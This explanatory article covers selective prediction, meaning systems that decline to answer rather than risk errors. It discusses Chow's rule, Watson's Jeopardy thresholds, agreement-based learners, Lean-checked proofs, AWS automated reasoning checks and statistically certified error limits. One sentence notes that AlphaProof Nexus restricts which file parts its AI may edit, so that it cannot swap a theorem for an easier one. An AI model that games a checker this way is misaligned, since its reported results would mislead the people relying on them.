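# Correct or declined: AI systems that must answer correctly or say they will not answer

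## How a system that may decline is measured, with IBM's Watson as the example

Most computer systems that answer questions return an answer to every question, even if it is a bad one. Some can instead decline, which means saying openly that they will not answer because the answer might be wrong. Researchers also call this abstaining, and they study it as "selective prediction" and "classification with a reject option". A system that used this option perfectly would answer correctly whenever it could and decline otherwise.

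The idea is much older than chatbots. In the 1950s, engineers wanted machines to read the printed figures on bank cheques, and a machine that misread a figure could do more damage than one that set the cheque aside for a clerk. The same reasoning now applies when someone asks a language model, the text-generating system behind a chatbot, about a drug dose or a court ruling. It does not apply when a model refuses a request to prevent harm, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model may well be able to supply.

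Supporters of letting an assistant decline to answer expect this to make it more predictable and transparent, because it would show the limits of its knowledge. Testing this takes some care, because a system can look reliable by answering very few questions.

### Three outcomes instead of two

A system that always answers can be measured fairly well by its accuracy, the share of all questions it gets right. Once a system may decline, each question has three possible outcomes (correct, wrong and declined), and accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from declined questions.

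Suppose two systems take the same test of 100 questions and each gets 60 right. System A gets the other 40 wrong. System B gets 5 wrong and declines to answer 35. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but a person who acts on every answer will act on 40 wrong answers from A and only 5 from B.

Coverage is the share of all questions that a system answers. Accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct, and one minus that figure is the selective risk. System A has 100% coverage and 60% accuracy on answered questions, while System B has 65% coverage and 92% accuracy. Neither measure is enough alone, because a system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have perfect accuracy on answered questions, and any system can reach full coverage by never declining.

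### The accuracy-coverage curve

To decide when to decline, most systems give each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise declines. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. Plotting accuracy against coverage at every threshold gives the accuracy-coverage curve.

Ten answers are enough to draw one. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence score. Answers 5, 8 and 10 are wrong.

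| Answer | Outcome | Coverage if the system stops here | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

A user who accepts no wrong answers must set the threshold above the error at number 5, which limits coverage to 40%. Three of the six answers below that threshold are correct, so they become needless declines, or refusals to answer questions that the system would have answered correctly. A user who accepts one wrong answer in seven gets 70% coverage from the same system. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 80% to 86% as coverage grows from 50% to 70%, so a stricter threshold does not always make the answers more accurate.

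How much a system knows is separate from how well its scores sort right answers from wrong ones. With perfect sorting, the seven correct answers would come first, and accuracy would stay at 100% up to 70% coverage. If the scores carried no information, accuracy would be around 70% at any threshold. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) made the same comparison in *Building Watson*, using two imaginary systems that each get 40% of all questions right. The one with perfect confidence scores reaches 80% accuracy when it answers only the half of the questions it is surest of, while the one with meaningless scores stays at 40% however many it answers.

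Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, by the area under it. A smaller area is better. For the ten answers, the area is the average of the ten selective risks, about 0.128. Scores that sorted the answers perfectly would give 0.065, and uninformative scores would give about 0.30.

The area averages over every level of coverage, including levels at which nobody would run the system. A different set of ten answers, with errors at numbers 6, 7 and 10, has an area of 0.122, slightly better than that of the original ten, and a longer error-free stretch. Yet at 70% coverage only 71% of the given answers are right, against 86% for the original ten. A buyer who needs 70% coverage and chooses by area would therefore pick the worse system for that purpose.

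The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. If the ten scores ran from 99% down to 90% in the same order, the curve would be the same, even though the system would have at least 90% confidence in every answer and get three of the ten wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In a calibrated system, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters whenever scores are read as probabilities, as they are in the standard method of choosing a threshold.

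### Chow's rule

That method starts from how serious a mistake would be. The engineer C. K. Chow worked it out in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In 1957 Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, studying machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. The 1957 paper assigns a loss to each outcome and derives the decision with the lowest expected loss.

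In the form now usual for question answering, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average p − (1 − p)L points. Answering beats declining when that sum is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

Chow's formula assigns separate losses to a misreading, a rejection and a correct reading, and it reduces to this one when those losses are L, 0 and −1. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making. Ordinary tests have this weakness, which OpenAI later proposed to fix by telling language models the penalty for a wrong answer.

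By 1970 Chow had moved to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, which later built Watson, and had worked out the rule's consequences. The rule allows an answer only if its chance of being wrong is at most t = 1/(1 + L), so the selective risk cannot exceed t. With a penalty of 9, t is 10%, and at least 90% of the given answers will be right in the long run.

Answers just under a 90% threshold are right about nine times in ten, so declining 100 more of them prevents about 10 errors but also discards about 90 correct answers. Chow proved in 1970 that, in general, declining prevents the most errors per answer declined when a system first starts to do it, and each further gain in accuracy requires more declines than the one before.

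Chow also found that this relation could be used to work out a machine's error rate without checking its answers. This was useful because finding errors required slow, expensive human inspection, while rejections were easy to count. As the threshold rises, the machine rejects further small batches of answers, and the chance of error in each batch is already known. Adding up the expected errors from these batches gives the error rate.

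All of this assumes that p is the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates are off, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. But as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system with a threshold of 80% only needs to establish that an answer's probability is above 80%. Whether the true figure is 88% or 96% doesn't affect the decision, so calibration matters most close to the threshold. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still defines optimal rejection by Chow's rule, and proves that a method built on ratios of probability densities can reproduce the rule's decisions.

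### What a system can promise

A strict guarantee means that no answer the system gives is wrong, as long as the stated assumptions hold. Chow's 1957 paper describes such an "error-free system", which reads a character only when the signal could have come from no other character and rejects everything else.

A small example from the 1970 paper quantifies this. Two kinds of pattern occur equally often. The first produces readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second produces readings spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, so a reading between 0.5 and 1 could have come from either. A machine that always answers makes the fewest errors by assigning those readings to the first kind, and it is still wrong on 12.5% of all patterns. A machine that rejects those readings makes no errors, but it turns away 37.5% of all patterns, two-thirds of which the first machine would have classified correctly.

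All of this depends on the readings staying inside their ranges. If the noise follows a bell curve, which has no outer limit, any reading could in principle come from either kind of pattern, and an error-free machine would have to reject them all.

A statistical guarantee is a weaker requirement. The error rate must stay below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, for example below 5% with 95% probability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of such a bound for language models. Some answers will still be wrong, and the guarantee does not identify which ones.

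Many systems offer neither. They tend to decline when their confidence is low, and the only evidence of their reliability is how they did on one set of test questions. The ten answers in the table are evidence of this kind. Setting the threshold after number 4 would have left only correct answers, but a system that is right only half the time gets four answers in a row right about once in sixteen attempts.

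### Watson: a machine built around the curve

IBM's Watson was a computer system built between 2007 and 2011 to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. Three contestants hear a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. A contestant who stays silent neither gains nor loses. These rules match Chow's scoring with an error penalty of 1, except that a contestant declines by staying silent rather than by saying so.

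IBM's engineers accordingly set their goal as a point on the curve. Ferrucci and colleagues put it at roughly 70% of clues answered, with more than 80% of those answers right, in three seconds or less. (They write "percent answered" for coverage and "precision" for accuracy on answered questions.)

IBM based Watson's goal on how human winners had played. In nearly 2,000 past games, the winners on average answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. IBM plotted the games as a cloud of points, the "Winners Cloud", and aimed to raise Watson's curve into it.

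The comparison somewhat favors Watson. A human winner's coverage counts only the clues on which that person beat two rivals to the buzzer, whereas Watson's curve comes from tests with no rivals. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, estimated how often people try to answer, whether or not they win the buzzer. By their estimate, average contestants tried 61% of clues with 87% accuracy, the hundred most successful players in their records tried 80% with 89%, and the top ten tried about 86% with 92%. A machine that only just met IBM's target would have scored well below the champions on both measures.

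IBM began with PIQUANT, a question-answering system it already had, which was among the best of its day in a research competition with simpler questions. The team spent four weeks adapting it and tried it on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues. It got 13% of them right overall, and only 47% right among the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest.

Two further trials showed why Watson needed both wide coverage of the clues and informative confidence scores. A system that relied on plain text search did better over the full set of clues, but its curve was nearly flat because search-engine scores were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. A system that looked answers up in databases had more informative scores when it found a match, but its accuracy fell quickly as it tried more clues.

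In DeepQA, the design the team adopted at the end of 2007, the whole system contributed to estimating confidence. For each clue, Watson generated several hundred candidate answers. More than 50 scoring programs then examined the candidates that survived a first filter, with checks such as whether a person had been alive at the date in the clue. Murdock and Tesauro describe the last step in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*. A statistical model, trained on about 25,000 old clues with known answers, added up the evidence using learned weights and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1, which Watson used as the probability that the answer was right. The team also tried decision trees and neural networks for this step, but simple logistic regression worked best.

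The same two engineers explain that the team did not rely on overall accuracy alone because it doesn't measure how good the confidence scores are. The team also tracked accuracy on the 70% of clues Watson was most confident about, and average accuracy between 30% and 80% coverage, an area measure limited to the range that mattered for the game. When the engineers switched off a group of programs that check whether a candidate answer is the right type (a city, for example, when the clue asks for a city), accuracy dropped more at 70% coverage than at 100%. This showed that the programs had been improving Watson's confidence scores as well as its answers.

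Ferrucci and colleagues plotted the curve for seven versions, dated December 2007 to April 2010, and it rose over that period. By the end of 2008, when Watson answered 70% of the clues in a test of 12,000 that the developers had not seen, about 70% of its answers were right. At that stage, a single processor took two hours to produce one answer. By 2010, accuracy at the same coverage had reached about 85%, above the target, and Watson answered most questions within five seconds. A slide by IBM Research (2010) extends the series to November 2010.

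These figures also give a rough estimate of how many correct answers Watson lost by declining. Being right on 85% of 70 clues gives about 60 correct answers in every 100 clues. When Watson answered every clue, its accuracy was about 67% to 70%. So it would have got roughly eight to ten of the 30 clues it passed over right, and the other 20 or so wrong. Under the rules of the game, avoiding those errors was worth losing the correct answers.

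### A threshold that moved with the game

With an error penalty of 1, Chow's rule puts the threshold at 50%. Tesauro and colleagues report that Watson used a threshold near 50% in the great majority of situations. Human contestants who heard this during practice games thought it was recklessly low, but the team's later analysis suggested that the threshold was, if anything, too high early in a game.

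Declining in *Jeopardy!* lowers a player's chance of winning, because it leaves the clue to two opponents, who may well score. Let G be the rise in that chance after a correct answer, and N the change, a negative number, when the player declines. A wrong answer lowers the chance by about G and also leaves the clue to the opponents, so the total change is about N − G. If c is the player's confidence, answering is worthwhile when cG + (1 − c)(N − G) is at least N, which gives a threshold of G/(2G − N). For a $1,000 clue early in the game, G was about 3.25 percentage points and N about −0.96, so the threshold was about 0.436. For lower-value clues, which opponents answer more easily, simulations gave a threshold of 0.42.

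An opponent's wrong answer is a sign that the clue is hard. In the simulations, the threshold for a $1,000 clue rose to about 0.67 after one wrong answer and 0.78 after two.

Watson nevertheless kept its default threshold of 50%. Tesauro and colleagues think this may have been prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level. Answers with a confidence of 50% were right somewhat less than half the time, so a threshold of 44% would have let through answers that were less likely to be right than the calculation assumed.

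Near the end of a game the threshold could change sharply, because Watson was then maximising its chance of winning rather than its expected score. In one example, a last $2,000 clue remains before the final round and the two humans have 13,000 and 6,600. With a score just below 13,000, Watson should answer at a confidence as low as 0.12, since a correct answer would take it into the lead. Just above 13,000 the threshold jumps to 0.65, because an error would now lose the lead. At 23,000 Watson should never answer, because even a correct answer would leave it short of the 26,000 it needs to secure the win. A player can at most double a score in the final round, so a leader with more than twice the second-placed score has already won.

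*Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by the project's head, David Ferrucci, oversimplifies in saying that the threshold went up when Watson was ahead and down when it was behind. In one practice game, Watson was far ahead, with 28,000 to its rivals' 13,500 and 12,800 and an $800 clue left, but the best threshold was zero, so even a wild guess was worth making. A right answer would have settled the game, and a wrong one would have left Watson at 27,200, still more than double the nearest rival's score.

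In February 2011 Watson played a two-game televised match against Jennings and Brad Rutter, and won with 77,147 points to 24,000 and 21,600. The result is weak evidence about the curve. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand that a few games are a poor measure of how well a system answers questions, since a couple of large bets can decide them. Watson also had an advantage in speed, and Tesauro and colleagues estimated that it would win a contested buzzer about 70% of the time against two players of that class. The 55 practice games against strong former champions in late 2010, of which Watson won 39, are better evidence, though the buzzer and betting strategy contributed to those wins too. Nothing in the design guaranteed a limit on wrong answers. IBM had a curve measured on old clues and good reason to expect that new ones would be similar.

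The best-remembered moment of the match came in the final round, where every contestant must write down an answer, so Watson could not decline. The category was U.S. cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle from that war. Watson answered "Toronto". According to Gianchandani's report, its confidence in that answer was 14%, with Chicago at 11% and Omaha at 10%. On an ordinary clue, such a low score would normally have kept Watson silent. Watson could not lower its bet in response to the score either, because contestants bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue.

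## Systems that answer only when they can prove the answer

Watson's confidence threshold reduced its wrong answers but could not rule them out, so a strict guarantee needs a different test for when to answer. There are two known ways to get that guarantee. A system that learns from examples can keep every rule that fits them and answer only when all those rules agree. Or a system can find its answer by any method, as long as a separate program accepts a proof of the answer before the user sees it.

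### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

Suppose a computer has to learn a fairground ride's minimum height from records of who got on. It is programmed to assume only that everyone at or above the minimum gets on and everyone below it does not. It has records of 99 visitors, whose heights are drawn uniformly at random between 100 and 200 cm. The tallest person who was refused was 139.2 cm, and the shortest person who got on was 140.9 cm.

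Any cut-off between those two heights fits the records. Under all of these cut-offs, a visitor of 150 cm is allowed on and a visitor of 130 cm is not, so the computer can answer both questions with certainty. A visitor of 140 cm is allowed on under some of the cut-offs but not others, so the computer declines to answer.

The system seldom has to decline. Unless the true cut-off is very close to 100 or 200 cm, the nearest record on each side of it is on average about 1 cm away, so the gap is about 2 cm wide and contains about 2% of new visitors. Luck in which records the system has affects its coverage but not the correctness of its answers. In about 4% of possible sets of records, the gap is wider than 5 cm.

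A computer that always answered, using the middle of the gap as its cut-off, would give the wrong answer for 0.5% of visitors on average. Declining to answer throughout the gap prevents those errors, but for each error prevented, the computer also declines three times when its answer would have been correct.

### From tax rules to a general theory

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined this behavior for programs that learn yes-or-no rules. They call a learning method reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", though it may output "I don't know". A program that always outputs "I don't know" is also reliable, so they also require the program to decline no more than a chosen small share of cases. Unlike reliability, this second requirement need only hold with high probability.

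Rivest and Sloan's example is the American tax definition of a dependent, which combines a person's income, age, education and relationship to the taxpayer. Learning it from examples all at once can take impractically long, so they have a teacher split it into small steps, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teach one step per lesson. For each step, the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit. In later lessons, it uses an example only if, within each earlier list, all the formulas give the same answer for that example. The finished program may still decline a very rare case, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died. It can identify which step caused this, so that a teacher can give more examples of that step.

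The coverage guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops that assumption and lets questions arrive in any order, even the hardest one for the learner. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". When it declines, it finds out the true answer, and there must be a limit on how often it declines.

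If the list of candidate rules is finite and the feedback contains no errors, that limit is one less than the number of rules. The learner declines only when two remaining rules disagree, and the true answer then eliminates at least one of them. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights unless another, the peacemaker, is present. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner declines at most 89 times before it can always predict whether there will be a fight. A learner that memorized the outcome for each possible group of drinkers might decline 1,024 times.

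For some kinds of rule, a learner that must never be wrong may have to decline far more often than a learner that guesses would be wrong. One example is a rule of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", where the conditions come from a list of n. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not make mistakes can need on the order of 2^(n/2) declines. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes against roughly a million declines. The fairground computer would have no limit on its number of declines if it could not make mistakes, because someone choosing the visitors could always send one from inside the remaining gap, which shrinks but never closes.

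In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call zero error with certainty "perfect learning". They prove that no method that achieves it can have higher coverage than one that answers whenever all the rules that fit the examples agree. If a method also answered a case on which two of these rules disagree, its answer would be wrong under at least one of them, and either could be the true rule.

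They also give a minimum coverage for a finite set of F rules. After m random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (F ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 100 rules and δ at 5%, the system will answer at least 92.8% of new cases after 1,000 examples and at least 99.3% after 10,000. This formula depends on the number of rules itself, whereas the standard theory of learning without declines depends only on its logarithm. With a million rules, the formula gives no guarantee until there are about 700,000 examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

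There is a shortcut for checking whether all the rules agree. The system adds the new case to its examples twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If each version has at least one rule that fits it, the system declines. If only one version does, the system gives that version's answer.

### How coverage falls to zero and how the guarantee fails

With infinitely many rules, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct an example in which the rules are all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. The "yes" cases lie on one arc and the "no" cases on another, and the arcs bulge toward each other. However many examples the system has seen, a line can still separate a new point on an arc from the known points around it. Some lines that fit the data therefore classify the new point as "yes" and others as "no", so the system has to decline every new case, even though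 a single line separates the arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener designed this example to be difficult, and they also prove that useful coverage is possible when the cases form bell-shaped clusters.

When the true rule is not among the candidates, the system can give wrong answers, which is worse than zero coverage. Suppose the fairground ride also refuses anyone taller than 200 cm. No single cut-off describes that policy, but none of the 99 recorded visitors was that tall, so a minimum height still fits the records perfectly. All the computer's remaining rules agree that a visitor of 205 cm may get on, so it will give that wrong answer with certainty. Li and colleagues state explicitly that if the true rule lies outside the set, the limit on declines must still hold but the answers need not be accurate.

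Wrong records can do the same damage. Suppose a clerk mistakenly recorded that the 139.2 cm visitor got on, and the next-tallest visitor turned away was 137.5 cm. The records still fit a cut-off, now somewhere between those two heights. If the true cut-off is 140 cm, the computer will wrongly admit everyone between 139.2 and 140 cm, and nothing in its data reveals the problem. Most wrong records would be easier to notice because no cut-off would fit the data.

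The remedy is to assume that some records may be wrong and keep every rule that fits all but a few of them. More rules then remain, so they agree less often. Allowing for one wrong record among the 99 widens the fairground gap by one record on each side and doubles the average share of declines to about 4%.

That remedy does not help when identical cases can have different outcomes, as when two patients with the same test results have different illnesses. El-Yaniv and Wiener concede that perfect learning makes little sense in such a setting. Their sequel, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011), replaces perfect learning with the goal of matching the best rule in the set wherever the system answers. The best rule can itself be wrong, so the answers are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

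### A parser that declined four questions in ten

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) tried the agreement method on real language. The paper describes a semantic parser, which translates a question into a query that a database can run. The parser learns from pairs of questions and queries, and it assumes that each word always contributes the same pieces to the query.

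Under that assumption, the parser can add and subtract questions. If it has seen "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can take the query for the first, subtract the query for the second and add the query for the third. The result is the query for "area of Ohio", which the parser produces without working out which word stands for which piece of the query.

Infinitely many word-to-query mappings may fit the same examples. Khani and colleagues prove that the program needs to compare only two of them, chosen in a suitably random way. If both give the same query, then with probability 1 all the others do too. For their main test they used an even simpler version, which answers only if it can build the new question by adding and subtracting training questions.

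The parser was trained on 600 questions from GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, such as "what river runs through the most states", and tested on the other 280. It recovered the right pieces for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, the pieces fitted together in only one way, so it produced a complete query for 59% of the test questions, or about 165. All of these queries were correct, and the parser declined to answer the other questions.

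The guarantee did not strictly apply here, because the assumption about words is false. For example, "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city. The team reduced the problem by treating pairs of neighboring words as units and removing training examples that did not fit. The perfect score is therefore only a test result, and a parser with a true error rate of 1.8% would still get 165 queries in a row right about one time in twenty.

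The best conventional parser of the time answered 91.1% of the questions correctly, or about 255 right and 25 wrong. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable, partly because the other systems relied on more hand-tuning. Taken at face value, the cautious parser gave about 90 fewer correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times the credit for a correct one.

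They also tested the method on artificial examples with corrupted training labels. When they set the program to allow for the maximum number of corrupted labels, it made no errors, but its coverage fell as that number rose. A faster version of the method cannot allow for corrupted labels. If it tolerates any mismatch, slightly altered copies of every mapping also fit the data, so the mappings never agree and the program always declines to answer.

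GeoQuery had a vocabulary of 172 words, but a general assistant takes questions on any subject. Nobody can write down a set of rules for such questions that is sure to include the true one, so a general assistant cannot guarantee its answers this way.

### Releasing only proofs that a computer has checked

The other approach does not depend on the reliability of whatever produces the answer. It works best in mathematics, where a correct answer can come with a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the stated theorem. A language model can propose many faulty proofs without harm if the system releases only proofs that the kernel accepts. A better model lets the system answer more questions, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality.

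*Eureka* (November 2026) describes a public service of this kind. An AI model with freely available trained parameters runs on a supercomputer and searches for a proof, while a pool of machines running Lean checks its attempts. A separate program, Comparator, makes a final check before the service returns a result. The model's search takes 86% of the running time, and Lean's checking takes 9%.

Such systems now decline few competition problems. Eureka's coverage is at least 99% on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

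Research problems are harder for these systems to answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Eureka* notes that a basic loop, in which a model writes a proof and Lean checks it, also resolved them, but at greater cost on the hardest ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of the same name that produced checked proofs of all seven target theorems from two recent research papers. The commercial system Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

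A decline from such a system reveals little about the problem. The theorem may be false, the search may have ended too early, or the checker may have run out of time. *h1* (2026) reports, for example, that every attempt by the h1 system at Erdős problem 125 ended in a Lean timeout, so the system had no accepted proof to release. With the agreement method, a decline at least shows that the examples do not determine the answer.

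### The gap between the question and the formal statement

Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as written in Lean. Suppose a user asks whether a − b + b always equals a. If the Lean version declares a and b to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Then 3 − 5 + 5 is 5, not 3, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that the statement is false, even though it is true for the subtraction the user had in mind.

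AlphaProof Nexus prevents one version of this problem by marking which parts of a Lean file the AI may edit, so that it cannot replace the theorem with an easier one. A mistake in the theorem's original wording would still go undetected unless someone who understands both the question and Lean compares the question with the theorem. This is much less work than checking the proof. In *LeanMarathon*, the proof for a paper on one Erdős problem is 8,513 lines of Lean, but the main result is a single claim that a certain infinite sum is irrational.

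The translation is harder to check for everyday questions because every exchange needs a new one. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that attempts this for company chatbots. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works and how well it performed.

A company supplies a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules. Language models turn it into logical rules, which staff can review and correct. When the company's chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, compares the three translations. If they differ in meaning, the product reports that the translation is ambiguous. If they match, the solver tests the conclusion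 against the policy. The result is "Valid" if the conclusion must be true, "Invalid" if it contradicts the rules, and "Satisfiable" if it could be true or false.

In one example, the solver caught a chatbot's error after two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 had judged the answer valid. A park charges $50, with 25% off in the low season and a 40% discount for seniors, plus a $10 fee for using a discount and 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. It is enough if the senior pays partly with credits, which the policy lets visitors buy at 60 cents per dollar of value. The total without credits is $35.75. Using them reduces the senior discount to 25%, but the total still falls to just under $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "Satisfiable".

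The main test by An and colleagues used 563 answers to questions about policy documents. Each checker judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. The answer was valid in 1,131 of these decisions and invalid in 558. Nobody had reviewed the logical rules that the language models extracted from the documents.

| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
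|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all approving | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses a theorem prover | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

With Amazon's standard setting, a chatbot that showed users only approved answers would show about 11% of its answers, and about one in 18 of those would be wrong. The checker failed to approve 85% of the valid answers. Requiring three matching translations instead of one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones. Having three language models judge the answers without using formal logic was only two percentage points less accurate and approved more than twice as many valid answers.

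The paper's headline figure is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which means that ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that approved only ten answers, all of them wrong, would have the same soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, but they chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. For a customer reading an approved answer, the relevant figure is the share of approved answers that were correct, which was 94.4%.

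AWS is less careful in its marketing. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance", but doesn't name the test behind the figure. In the paper's test, accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

If the solver works properly, the ten wrong approvals must come from faulty translations of the policies or the answers. Some content never reaches the solver. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that if a policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, the check might accept a student's claim to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". According to the same documentation, the product only reports its findings, so each company decides whether its chatbot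 withholds an answer that failed the check.

The findings can also help a chatbot correct itself. On policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a language model revise its rejected answers using the solver's feedback, and after three rounds the share of answers rated valid rose from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to be approved, but in a separate trial with up to ten revisions, the checker approved an answer to only one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. Four checkers based on language models approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

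Human review of the extracted rules improves both coverage and accuracy. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the automatic translation produced a rule denying refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated. It left out exceptions elsewhere in the document, such as the one for passengers the airline refused to let board. Before people corrected the rules, the checker approved 11 valid answers and 2 that were not valid in a set of 62 tests. After they spent several hours on corrections, it approved 20 valid answers and no others, but still failed to approve 24 valid ones. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 correct approvals and the reviewers had used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

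## Error limits certified on test questions

Developers can limit a model's errors even on subjects where nobody can write down the rules or check a proof. They run the model on questions with known answers, count its mistakes, and set the confidence threshold accordingly. This gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate, which holds only if new questions resemble the test questions. Twenty approvals without an error, as in the Ryanair case study, are still compatible with a true error rate of almost 14%, but a larger test narrows that range.

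### How a developer sets the threshold

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a simple version of the method, called CIC. The developer chooses a limit on the error rate among the answers the model gives, say 5%, and a confidence level, say 95%. The model then answers a set of held-out questions, which were not used to build the system. The developer records a confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was right.

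Any score works as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Dong and Shinnou had each model answer every question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Ten matching answers suggest high confidence, but a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

The developer then compares candidate thresholds. The table shows five of them for an invented set of 1,000 held-out questions.

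| Answers above the threshold | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 15 | 3% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 600 | 24 | 4% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 800 | 56 | 7% | 8.7% | 9.4% |

The upper bound allows for chance. Eight errors in 400 answers is a rate of 2%, but a system with a true error rate of 3.6% would still make eight errors or fewer in 5% of such tests, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is 3.6%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which for k errors in n answers is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is exactly 5%.

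The threshold that gives 600 answers fails because its bound of 5.6% is above the limit, even though the observed error rate of 4% is below it. The three stricter thresholds pass, and the developer uses the one that lets the model answer the most questions, 500 of the 1,000. If no threshold passes, CIC reports that the limit is unattainable for that model and score.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

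A 95% bound can be too low in up to 5% of tests. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the passing one that lets the system answer the most questions will tend to pick a threshold where the system happened to make few errors on the test. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%. In practice, the thresholds share most of their answers, so the chance is smaller but can still be well above 5%.

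The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each bound must hold with 99% confidence. The threshold with 500 answers then fails because its bound rises to 5.3%, so the system must use the threshold with 400 answers, which lowers coverage from 50% to 40%.

Another remedy, which can keep more answers, is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. This goes wrong only if the first threshold whose true error rate is above the limit passes its test. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the procedure needs no correction for testing several thresholds. In the example, it would keep the 500 answers.

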